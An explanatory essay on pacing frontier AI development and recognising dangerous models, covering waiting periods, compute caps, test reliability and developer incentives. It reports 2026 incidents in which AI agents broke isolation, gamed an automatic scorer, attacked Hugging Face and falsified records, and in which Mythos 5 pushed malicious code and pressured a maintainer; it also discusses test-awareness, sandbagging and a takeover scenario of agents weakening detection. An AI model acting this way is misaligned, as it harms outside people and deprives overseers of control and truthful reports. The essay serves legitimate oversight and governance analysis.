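|---|---|---|
| Train the model | Anything that model could do, including damage during training and tests | Progress on algorithms, or harm from models that already exist |
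| Use the model internally | Help with building the next model, and access to the company's own code | Damage during training and tests, or theft of the weights |
| Release the model | Misuse by customers, and distillation from the model's outputs | Anything that happens inside the company |

Public release is probably the most important decision for limiting misuse, because most criminals can only use a model that somebody offers them. It probably matters least for the risk that a misaligned system escapes human control, because such a system would need computing power and access to other machines, and it could find both inside the company that made it.

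Holding back only the release may speed up development. A company divides its computing power between customers and research, so chips that would have run the new model for customers could be used to build the next one. The lost revenue would eventually limit how many chips the company could buy, but that could take a while.

In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes pausing development from withholding models that a company has already developed. He quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who says the gaps between releases used to give researchers and society time to test each model and adapt to it. Hammond extended the trend in release dates and got roughly one new frontier model a day by January 2027. He doubted that daily releases made sense, and suspected that new models would be "private by default" by then. If so, a check before public release would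 miss most of them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computer systems, although nobody had asked them to. OpenAI's first statement, *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*, attributed the break-in to several models, including one it described as "pre-release". Its fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), gives the main role to a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a check before public release would never have applied to it. OpenAI was testing that model's hacking skills with fewer safeguards than customers' models have.

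The trouble began earlier, in training. In May and June, agents that should have been working alone found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. But when the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders who handled it did not know about the messages. The company closed the gaps it knew of and resumed testing. The agents were soon communicating again, and by 11 July they were attacking Hugging Face.

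OpenAI was unaware of the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A security alert on 19 July led the company to the agents' activity, and it linked that activity to Hugging Face the next day. Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion on 16 July.

OpenAI invited investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many of these agents had a task that the test's designers had not realised was impossible. They wanted to know how the automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it. Some recognised that the attack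 was outside their task and joined in anyway. According to OpenAI, the attack did not improve their scores.

These findings have some limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and studied mostly the week from 7 to 13 July. Events during training were outside their scope, so the evidence that the problem started there comes from OpenAI. Because they had so much material, they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and the agents were often unreliable. In about 7% of the records they evaluated, the agents had falsified part of what they had done. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted.

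The OpenAI incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks people should still worry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he fears that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

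A gate during training, such as a rule that stopped a run whenever agents broke out of isolation, might have prevented the attack, because the first warning came about six weeks earlier. A gate before testing could have required stronger isolation. But a company that refused to test dangerous skills at all would lose its best evidence about them. OpenAI has since tightened isolation and monitoring and delayed some training.

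### Why internal use for research is a separate decision

Companies can easily overlook that internal use is a decision, because it may involve little more than giving staff access to the model. But a model that helps with AI research helps produce a more capable model.

Mistakes are harder to undo when a company uses a model to help build its successor than in other internal uses. If a misaligned model has been drafting marketing emails, the company can switch it off and check the emails, but if it has been preparing training data or writing training code, its influence may persist in the next model. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a forecasting group, gives this as a reason to limit the models that companies use for research. A limit would delay when an AI could sabotage the research or train the next model to share its own goals.

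Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, describes how this could go wrong in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). A group of agents sets up a hidden operation inside an AI company, recruits later, more capable models, and weakens the systems meant to detect it. Meanwhile the company hands over more of its work to AI, until the group controls both the company and the development of future models. By then governments and armed forces may depend on those models too. In this scenario, the group doesn't need a public release to take over the company.

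Cotra wrote in August that agents would probably be *capable* of setting up such an operation within six months, but it is unclear whether they would try. The agents in July were trying to fool an automatic scorer and made little effort to hide from people. The later steps are more speculative, since the staff would have to miss the problem through several generations of models.

Recursive self-improvement increases the risk because it shortens the time between those generations. AI is already speeding up AI development, and in May Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). If researchers need two months to discover that a model is misaligned, they can still stop it from building a successor when the build takes a year, but when the build takes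 two weeks, several successors may exist before anyone knows.

### How much time would a waiting period buy?

A *waiting period* is a required interval before a company may use a new, stronger model to help build later ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes one to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. He says self-improvement ranges from using models to write code that filters data, which companies have done for years, to a model building its successor without human involvement, which he thinks would be dangerous for any company to attempt. His waiting period would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026).

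The day after Amodei published the proposal, Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimated its effects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Lifland uses two milestones. The first is an AI as good as the best human AI researchers, which would fully automate AI research. The second is an AI that could do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
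|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland also looked at a six-week pause in a single pretraining run while other research continued. In the model, this pause would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the effect.

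These figures come from the Project's own forecasting model, which treats AI progress as a loop in which computing power and researchers, both human and AI, produce better AI models, which then do more of the research. The forecasters compare the dates of each milestone with and without the waiting period, under a wide range of assumptions about how fast the loop runs. The table gives the median delay, so the delay was longer in half the cases.

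The delay to the later milestone can exceed the waiting period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new model takes eight months of work at today's speed and doubles the speed of research. Without a waiting period, the next four models arrive after 8, 12, 14 and 15 months. If each model has to wait two months before it can speed up research, they arrive after 8, 13, 16 and 18 months. The delay grows from one month for the second model to three months for the fourth, because each late model delays the next one further.

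The pretraining pause has so little effect because almost everything else continues. Researchers still run experiments and look for better algorithms, with help from the models they already have. Lifland compared one short interruption with a rule that applies to every model, so the comparison doesn't show that decisions about training matter less than decisions about internal use. A company that refused to train a dangerous system at all would prevent far more than either measure.

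Lifland says the estimates have "high uncertainty" and calls one of the assumptions generous. The 60-to-90-day calculation assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company that improved its models in many small steps might seldom trigger it. The real delay would then be shorter.

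Even the full delay is much shorter than the Project wants. In August it suggested that companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. It thought the public would also probably get each new model before the company's own researchers could use it, so outsiders would learn early what the model could do. And it expected the rule to have the most effect if self-improvement turned out to be fast, so people who doubt that it will be would lose little by agreeing.

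A rule about internal use would still be hard to enforce. An auditor would have to decide which of a model's activities counted as AI research, and a company could break the rule on computers that nobody was monitoring. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, concludes that even a rule about internal use needs a verified account of how the company uses its computing power.

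### Limit the research, or stop the unsafe models?

If companies had such accounts, governments could limit research directly. The AI Futures Project prefers this to Amodei's approach of stopping the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) set out the Project's plan to move computing power out of research that makes models more capable. Each company would first log what its chips were doing, separate this capability research from everything else, and publish the totals after an independent audit. In their illustration, a company cuts capability research from 64% of its computing power to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15% from January 2027 would delay the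 rapid phase of self-improvement by a year. They are not very confident in any detail of the plan, and they think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover unless governments used it to agree on something more durable.

Amodei rejects a general pause. He thinks it is infeasible, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that developers can build AI safely. He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. He does think a delay would be useful now in a way it was not in 2023, when models could not deceive people or act independently to any significant degree, so alignment researchers had little to study. Today's models can do both, and Amodei believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

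Amodei's approach is attractive because companies slow down only when there is a reason to. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, another post from the AI Futures Project, argues that by then it may be too late. Westover compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes might not work as well as expected. A company that has almost built a dangerous model has also done most of the work for anyone who steals its methods. Rivals will also find a promise to stop later hard to believe, whereas slowing down today is more credible because the company has already given something up.

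Westover's other main objection is that nobody yet knows how to show that a highly capable model is safe. Assessors would have to rely on judgement, under heavy commercial pressure, and would probably approve models they should have stopped. They could also hold up a safe model for too long.

The Project's own August proposals contain a good case for the other side. Their best guess at an ideal system is a limit on the risk a company may run, enforced by outside assessors. A fixed cap on research gains most of its extra time early, while models are still fairly weak, but time would be more valuable later, when the danger is greater and the models could help with safety research. Unlike a cap, a risk limit would also reward a company for choosing a safer design or withdrawing a model that misbehaved. Mowshowitz, too, is most interested in requiring companies to show that their models are safe,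 although he accepts that this is harder to put into practice.

The choice therefore depends mostly on whether outside assessors can now recognise a dangerous model and refuse it under pressure. If they can, stopping unsafe models is the better rule. Otherwise a cap is safer, because it does not rely on anyone recognising the danger. But a cap requires telling capability research from safety research. Much research serves both purposes, and Larsen and Dean admit that they have no crisp definition to separate the two.

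How much a cap would slow progress is also uncertain. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that a company with a tenth of the computing power for research would progress about six times more slowly, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 3.5 and 8. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete. In its model, halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of task length, but this assumes that better algorithms always require more experiments. If AI researchers could keep finding improvements without more chips, a cap would slow progress less.

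*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining improvements used in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the computing power that went into developing each. Barnett concluded that caps on computing power were unlikely, by themselves, to slow such innovation dramatically. However, among the improvements that took significant computing power to develop, the amount needed doubled every year, so a cap might have more effect in future. His data come from a time when people did nearly all the research. Once AI does much of it, a cap also limits how many AI systems a company can run as researchers.

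In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a company that can take computing power for safety research from customers instead of from capability research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, taking enough from customers early on cuts it to 51%. If the chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research did at most one percentage point better. That small gain is limited evidence against research caps, because the regulator in the model must meet a deadline for every new level of capability, which rules out long delays. The result is good evidence that safety research could get more computing power without a slowdown, but much weaker evidence about what a delay of several years would achieve.

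### Would a pause only store up progress for later?

Critics of pauses often make the *hardware overhang* argument, which holds that chips would accumulate while training was paused and AI would then advance suddenly when it resumed. A sudden advance could be more dangerous than steady progress because researchers would have no chance to study the models in between.

Suppose the computing power available for training doubles every year, and a rule freezes the size of training runs for two years. When the rule ended, a company could start a run four times as large as the last one. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* identifies two conditions for such a leap: the restriction must either end suddenly or be evaded, and progress must be able to catch up with where it would otherwise have been. Governments could avoid a leap by raising the limit in small steps.

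However, restrictions could end suddenly. The AI Futures Project worries that an international agreement might hold for years and then collapse, with the unused chips acting as "dry tinder". A research cap has a similar weakness, because a company could quickly switch chips from serving customers back to research. A waiting period leaves less room for a sudden jump in progress, since companies can use each new model in research after a few months at most.

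In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), Anton Leicht calls it a "blunder" to halt progress and then resume it in a worse position. He finds pacing more promising because governments could slow progress when institutions could not cope and speed it up when they could. But he adds that nobody has yet worked out what that would mean in practice.

The AI researcher David Krueger answered the overhang argument in his 2023 talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*. He argued that a much larger overhang than the one from spare chips is coming anyway, which he called the "human out of the loop overhang". A responsible company takes weeks to discuss its results and decide what to do next, while an AI system that made those decisions itself might need milliseconds. As models improve, a company that keeps people in charge will fall further behind the speed it could reach without them, and it could leap ahead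 at any time by removing them.

If Krueger is right, steady progress prevents a build-up only if people also give up control of the process, which most supporters of a pause want to avoid. However, he offered no measurements, and spare chips could still do harm even if he is right. A company that dropped human review as it came out of a long pause would have both kinds of overhang.

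## Can a dangerous system be recognised before it is built or released?

A rule that stops only unsafe models is useful only if somebody can tell which models are unsafe. The *recognition problem* is the difficulty of telling, before going ahead, that a system is too dangerous. Before training, there is no model to examine, so the decision depends on a forecast of what the run will produce. Once the model exists, testers can measure what it can do, but somebody still has to judge how it will behave in conditions that nobody tested. A mistake in the forecast, the measurements or the judgement about behaviour could lead a board to approve a dangerous system, even if it got the other two right.

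### Forecasting a model that does not exist yet

Shah and colleagues describe an *evidence dilemma*, in which developers have to prepare for severe harm before they have clear evidence of the capabilities that would cause it. They propose forecasting when models will cross certain capability thresholds and having safeguards ready by then. This relies on approximate continuity, the assumption that general capabilities will not jump far while computing power and research effort grow gradually. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time. They think that if AI went in a single step from chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, developers would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem.

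If the assumption holds, a company can make its forecasts more reliable by taking small steps and testing after each one. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposed safeguards for a hypothetical AI project run by the US government, including tests each time *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a set factor. At the time, OpenAI's policy called for tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Hastings-Woodhouse was less confident about continuity, and warned that new abilities can surprise even the developers.

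A forecast can also fail without any sudden jump. In 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models, reported that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete by themselves had been doubling every few months. The doubling had sped up, and recent models had exceeded the institute's earlier trends. A company that had used those trends to schedule its safeguards would have introduced them too late.

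Forecasting how a model will behave is harder than forecasting what it will be able to do. When UK AISI looked for cheating in its hacking tests, every model tried to cheat some of the time, but more capable models did not clearly cheat more or less than weaker ones. The institute thinks the details of training matter a great deal. So a board could not work out what a model will try to do even from a perfect forecast of its abilities. To stop dangerous models before training, a board will probably have to refuse some that would have turned out harmless.

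The forecasts are also least informative about the superhuman systems at the centre of this debate. Shah and colleagues plan for AI that matches or exceeds the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, but leave new risks from superintelligence to future work.

### What a test result is worth

Testing a finished model gives much better evidence, but the result depends on how hard the testers try. UK AISI found that agents' measured capability changed when it let them use more computing power during a test. A test that allows little computing power can therefore make a model look weaker than it would be for a user who gives it more. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

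A simple example shows how much a decision-maker can learn from an imperfect test. All the numbers are invented. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, meaning that a board that knew all the facts would refuse it. The tests catch 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models:

| Result | Dangerous models | Safe models | Chance that a model with this result is dangerous |
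|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 47% |

If a model passes the test, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 10% to 2.4%, which is a real improvement but far from proof that it is safe. If the test flags a model, the chance that it is dangerous is slightly under 50%, so a company that wants to release it can correctly say that the flag is probably a false alarm.

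Now suppose that dangerous models behave better when they notice a test, so the tests catch only 30% of them. Seventy dangerous models pass instead of 20, and the chance that a passing model is dangerous rises to 8%. The board's estimate before testing was 10%, so it has learned almost nothing. The board would also have trouble noticing the problem, because the number of flagged models falls from 170 to 120, as it could if developers were making safer models.

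Adding tests helps if they fail for different reasons. If a second test had the same error rates as the first and made independent mistakes, only about 0.5% of the models that passed both would be dangerous. If models recognised both tests in the same way, the second would add little.

### The test that went wrong in July

UK AISI also failed to recognise a danger in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on simulated networks. To test the limits of the models' abilities, the testers had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In ten runs, an agent went beyond its task and acted against real people or organisations. Nine of those were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious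 case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

The institute's job is to find this kind of behaviour, but it had not expected anything so severe. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Nobody had built a monitor to watch the test as it ran, and a general security alert revealed the activity instead. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe it could not succeed within the rules, but agents also misbehaved when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

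Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated. In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at UK AISI examined whether better information would have stopped it (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). On long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. In some runs, the model continued its task in a simulation without internet access. In others, the researchers asked it about the attack.

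When asked about the attack, Mythos 5 usually answered, with about four additions, that it would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when it continued the task, it attacked or prepared to attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 runs out of 25. An assessor who only asked Mythos 5 about the attack would have got the right answers but badly misjudged what it was going to do. Several other models showed the same gap between answers and actions, though its size depended partly on how the researchers worded the question.

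When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was not. It sometimes treated the 2026 date as a sign of a simulation, although its developer had deployed it in June 2026. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reasons, all of which favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded finishing tasks, but they did not have enough information about the training to confirm this.

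Bad reasoning of this kind also makes monitoring harder. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident, because the model's stated reasons made its actions look acceptable. Even a deliberate search can miss an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company searched roughly 141,000 records of tests and found three cases in which Claude models had got into real outside systems. It had overlooked a set of records, and found a fourth case, dating from January, only in August. A much wider search then found nothing else as severe.

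### Did the newer models improve, or notice the test?

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a clearly stated target, and recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to anyone other than that target.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
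| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

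Two models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5, scored zero for different reasons, so a board should not treat them alike. GPT-5.5 mostly refrained from attacking because it identified practical obstacles, so it might behave worse where an attack was easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task.

Even the better behaviour of the newer Anthropic models is hard to interpret, because they considered the possibility that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute it to better alignment. The invented example has the same ambiguity, since fewer flags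 could mean either safer models or weaker tests.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. A model that thinks nothing around it is real might do things it would not otherwise do, so its 32% attack rate could be too high. The attacks were still outside its instructions, however, and models can also think they are in a simulation when they are doing real work. OpenAI found such reasoning in 0.76% of its internal traffic. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even if the model said it was in a simulation.

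Good behaviour in a test deserves less trust. UK AISI tested whether two other Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, would sabotage safety research, and neither did so spontaneously. The institute called this encouraging but not sufficient, because it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and the models might have noticed they were being tested.

The October findings are also limited because they all come from hacking challenges and depend heavily on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what drives their behaviour. They are good evidence that a model's answers can be a poor guide to its conduct, but they do not show how often this happens in ordinary work.

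### When experts disagree

Experts disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. MIRI's research leaders expect human extinction unless governments act soon, whereas the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, calls the claim that AI could escape control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". These views about AI in general affect how someone interprets a test of a particular model.

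Two hypothetical board members see the same results from the tests in the invented example, with the original 80% detection rate. Before seeing them, one thinks that 1% of models are dangerous, and the other thinks that 50% are.

| Starting view | After a pass | After a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1% are dangerous | 0.2% | 7.5% |
| 50% are dangerous | 18% | 89% |

The worried member thinks a model that passed the tests is more dangerous than the relaxed member thinks a flagged model is. They can therefore vote differently even if they agree on every result and on how good the tests are.

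The decision can then depend on the voting rule. Suppose five board members put the chance that a model is dangerous at 0.2%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 40%, and each will accept a risk of up to 5%. Three vote to go ahead and two vote to stop. The model goes ahead under a simple majority, or if stopping it takes four votes, but not if approving it takes four votes. The average of the five estimates is about 11%, so a board that averaged them and applied the same 5% limit would refuse, even though most of its members are in favour.

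Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a supermajority for decisions that are dangerous or hard to reverse, such as using a new model internally, and a simple majority for the rest. The higher threshold makes sense because a board can correct a mistaken refusal later, but it also lets a minority block a safe model indefinitely.

The choice of board members could also determine the verdict. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk. Familiarity with those concepts strongly predicted how the experts saw the risk. Learning about the risk may change people's minds, or people may read about it because they already hold a view. Either way, a board of machine-learning researchers might judge the same evidence differently from a board of safety specialists. Hastings-Woodhouse would also have a separate team estimate the risk, so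 that the people deciding how much danger to accept could not adjust the estimate to suit their decision.

### Who should have to prove what?

When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. A board can let developers proceed unless someone shows that a model is dangerous, or it can stop them unless they show that it is safe.

The case for proceeding is that most models may well be safe, and stopping those means losing the good they would do. In the invented example, a board that approves every model that passes gets 810 safe models and 20 dangerous ones. That is better than approving none if a dangerous model does less than about 40 times as much harm as a safe one does good. If tests catch only 30% of the dangerous models, that threshold falls to about 12 times. This could be a reasonable bet for a model that might help criminals steal passwords,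 but it clearly isn't for a system that might permanently take control from people.

This rule also gives companies a reason to test less, because a company that tests less will find less danger and have fewer reasons to stop. The rule works best when someone other than the developer looks for danger, such as independent evaluators stationed at the company or a government that requires tests by law.

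Hastings-Woodhouse argues for the stricter rule. At each checkpoint, from before pretraining to each expansion of the model's permissions, the technical team would have to present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe for a particular use. If the team could not, the project would stop, whether because of a fault in the model or a gap in the science. Other dangerous industries work this way. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, requires reactor designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

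Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of a meltdown partly from how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has comparable figures for a misaligned AI. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that full safety cases for models much more advanced than those of 2025 were not yet possible, and concludes that pauses would probably be necessary. A critic could fairly say that such pauses amount to a ban, since they would stop safe models along with dangerous ones.

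How many safe models the stricter rule blocks depends on the quality of the tests. Suppose the board will accept a 1% chance of danger. A model that passes one test still has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous, so the board refuses all 1,000 models, 900 of them safe. With two independent tests of the same quality, it can approve the 733 models that pass both, only four of which are dangerous. But if each test catches only 30% of the dangerous models, the board needs ten independent tests to get below 1%, and false alarms would block about two thirds of the safe models. Requiring more tests therefore cannot make up for poor ones, but the rule gives developers a strong reason to invest in better tests.

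The stricter rule is hardest to satisfy before training, when there is no model to test. A developer could argue that the next model will be only slightly more capable than one that outsiders have already tested, and that the developer's security would hold even if this forecast were wrong. That might be enough for a modest step, but little evidence would support the argument for a system far beyond anything tested, and a mistake might be impossible to correct. The burden of proof should then be on the developer, even if no developer can yet meet it.

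The burden of proof can also change during a project. Hastings-Woodhouse would let even junior technical staff halt a training run on suspicion alone, much as any Toyota assembly worker can pull a cord to stop the production line. Keeping the run stopped would require approval from increasingly senior people, which would limit the damage from a false alarm or a saboteur. The team would have to convince the board that continuing was safe before restarting the run.

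## Why would a developer go ahead with a system it believes to be dangerous?

A developer's board might approve a system it believes to be dangerous because of pressure from rivals. Even without rivals, it might go ahead because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Economists call such harm to outsiders an *externality*. A factory that dumps waste in a river keeps the savings while people downstream get the dirty water, so it dumps more than they would agree to.

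### Two thresholds for the same risk

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer expects to gain $10 billion from deploying a system and counts a catastrophe as a $1 trillion loss to itself. That loss might include the whole value of the company and whatever its leaders would pay to protect themselves and their families. Deployment is worthwhile for the developer if

gain > chance of catastrophe × loss

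so it goes ahead at any risk below $10 billion ÷ $1 trillion, or 1%. A society that counts the loss as $1,000 trillion and the gain as the same $10 billion would stop at 0.001%, one chance in 100,000.

| Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected result | Society's expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005% | Gains about $10 billion | Gains $5 billion |
| 0.1% | Gains $9 billion | Loses $990 billion |
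| 2% | Loses $10 billion | Loses about $20 trillion |

When the developer and society both put the risk from the system at 0.1%, the developer still wants to go ahead and society wants it to stop. Better tests would not settle that disagreement.

The figure of $1,000 trillion is probably low, since it comes to $125,000 for each of about 8 billion people. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) uses a value of around $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old American, and that leaves out future generations. Values for poorer countries would be lower, but probably not low enough to close the gap.

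### Knowing about the danger may not be enough

In *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts concluded that knowing an AI system might cause human extinction probably would not reliably remove the economic incentive to deploy it. People can have this incentive even if they strongly want humanity to survive, as long as they don't value its survival radically more than everything else they want. The system must also benefit them, and the catastrophe must be uncertain or distant enough that they can expect to enjoy the benefit.

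In one of her scenarios, a customer can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human lawyer for $10,000. The customer believes that AI systems like this one are gradually taking resources and power away from humanity, and is troubled by this. But one legal case adds very little to the problem, so the customer hires the AI.

Her other scenario is closer to a developer's decision. Someone must choose between deploying the largest model so far and trying to call the project off. They believe that models will become an existential threat at some scale, and they put the chance that this one is large enough to be one at 1%. Calling off the project would badly damage their career. They value humanity's future more than that career, but less than ten times as much. A 1% chance of losing that future therefore matters less to them than losing a tenth of their career, so they deploy. If calling off the project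 would end their career, stopping would make sense only if they valued humanity's future more than a hundred times as much as the career.

The same reasoning applies to the next model. If the developer again estimates a 1% risk of catastrophe, it deploys again. After 100 such decisions with independent risks, the chance of a catastrophe is about 63%. The developer would stop only if it noticed the risk rising, so the recognition problem applies here too.

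Grace expects such situations to be common if advanced AI poses an extinction risk. People usually care much less about future strangers than about themselves, and many say they don't intrinsically care whether humanity lasts. An AI that mines coal as aggressively as possible could also benefit a mining company for years before it had enough power to do serious damage. Her last reason is that the harm might arrive decades after the decision. That reason looks weaker now, because Amodei's warning about misaligned agents taking over the internet was about the next 6 to 12 months, and a developer who expects trouble that soon has to expect to suffer from it too. AI Impacts argues from incentives and gives no data on how real developers weigh them.

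### Useful before it is trustworthy

People are unlikely to deploy a badly misaligned system on purpose if it is obviously useless. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) gives the example of house-cleaning robots. If developers could not stop the robots from killing people's cats, the robots would probably not be profitable, so few would be deployed and few cats would die.

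Krueger, in his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, described what happens as alignment improves. The system starts doing many useful things, but it does them imperfectly, and nobody understands how it does them or has good reason to trust it. The incentive to deploy it is nevertheless huge. He called this stage the "ditch of danger". These invented numbers show how the risk could rise before it falls:

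| How well aligned | Chance that the developer deploys it | Chance of catastrophe if it does | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Partly | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Very well | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

In this scenario, research that took a system from poorly to partly aligned would make the world 18 times more dangerous, unless the developer waited for the rest of the research. Anthropic's Mythos 5 could be a mild real example, since it was already deployed when it misbehaved in UK AISI's July test.

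Krueger also imagined someone who could make a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. He wanted to say he would refuse, but he thought that if such systems existed, everyone would probably die very quickly. With the figures used above, society would break even on this bet, since a millionth of $1,000 trillion is $1 billion, but the developer would count the risk as a cost of only $1 million.

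Carlsmith's central worry is that it will probably be much easier to build a system that looks good enough to use than one that would never seek power in ways its developers did not intend. He compares such systems to genetically engineered chimpanzees that are much cleverer than people. They live in a laboratory and will design vaccines or military strategies in return for food and entertainment, but they would take power if that got them more. If a pandemic started, even people who knew about the risk would feel strong pressure to use them.

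Carlsmith says the decision to deploy depends partly on what developers believe about the system and partly on what they think they could gain or lose. They could gain money, power, prestige or a cure for a disease. Some of those benefits would be real even if the system was misaligned, because it might do useful work for years before it turned on anyone. Developers might also expect to contain any trouble. But unsafe products can be very expensive. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Carlsmith also warns against relying too much on abstract models of incentives. Drug companies have strong reasons to rush too, yet their products are reasonably safe, perhaps because of regulation, legal liability and the market.

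### Wouldn't the developers die too?

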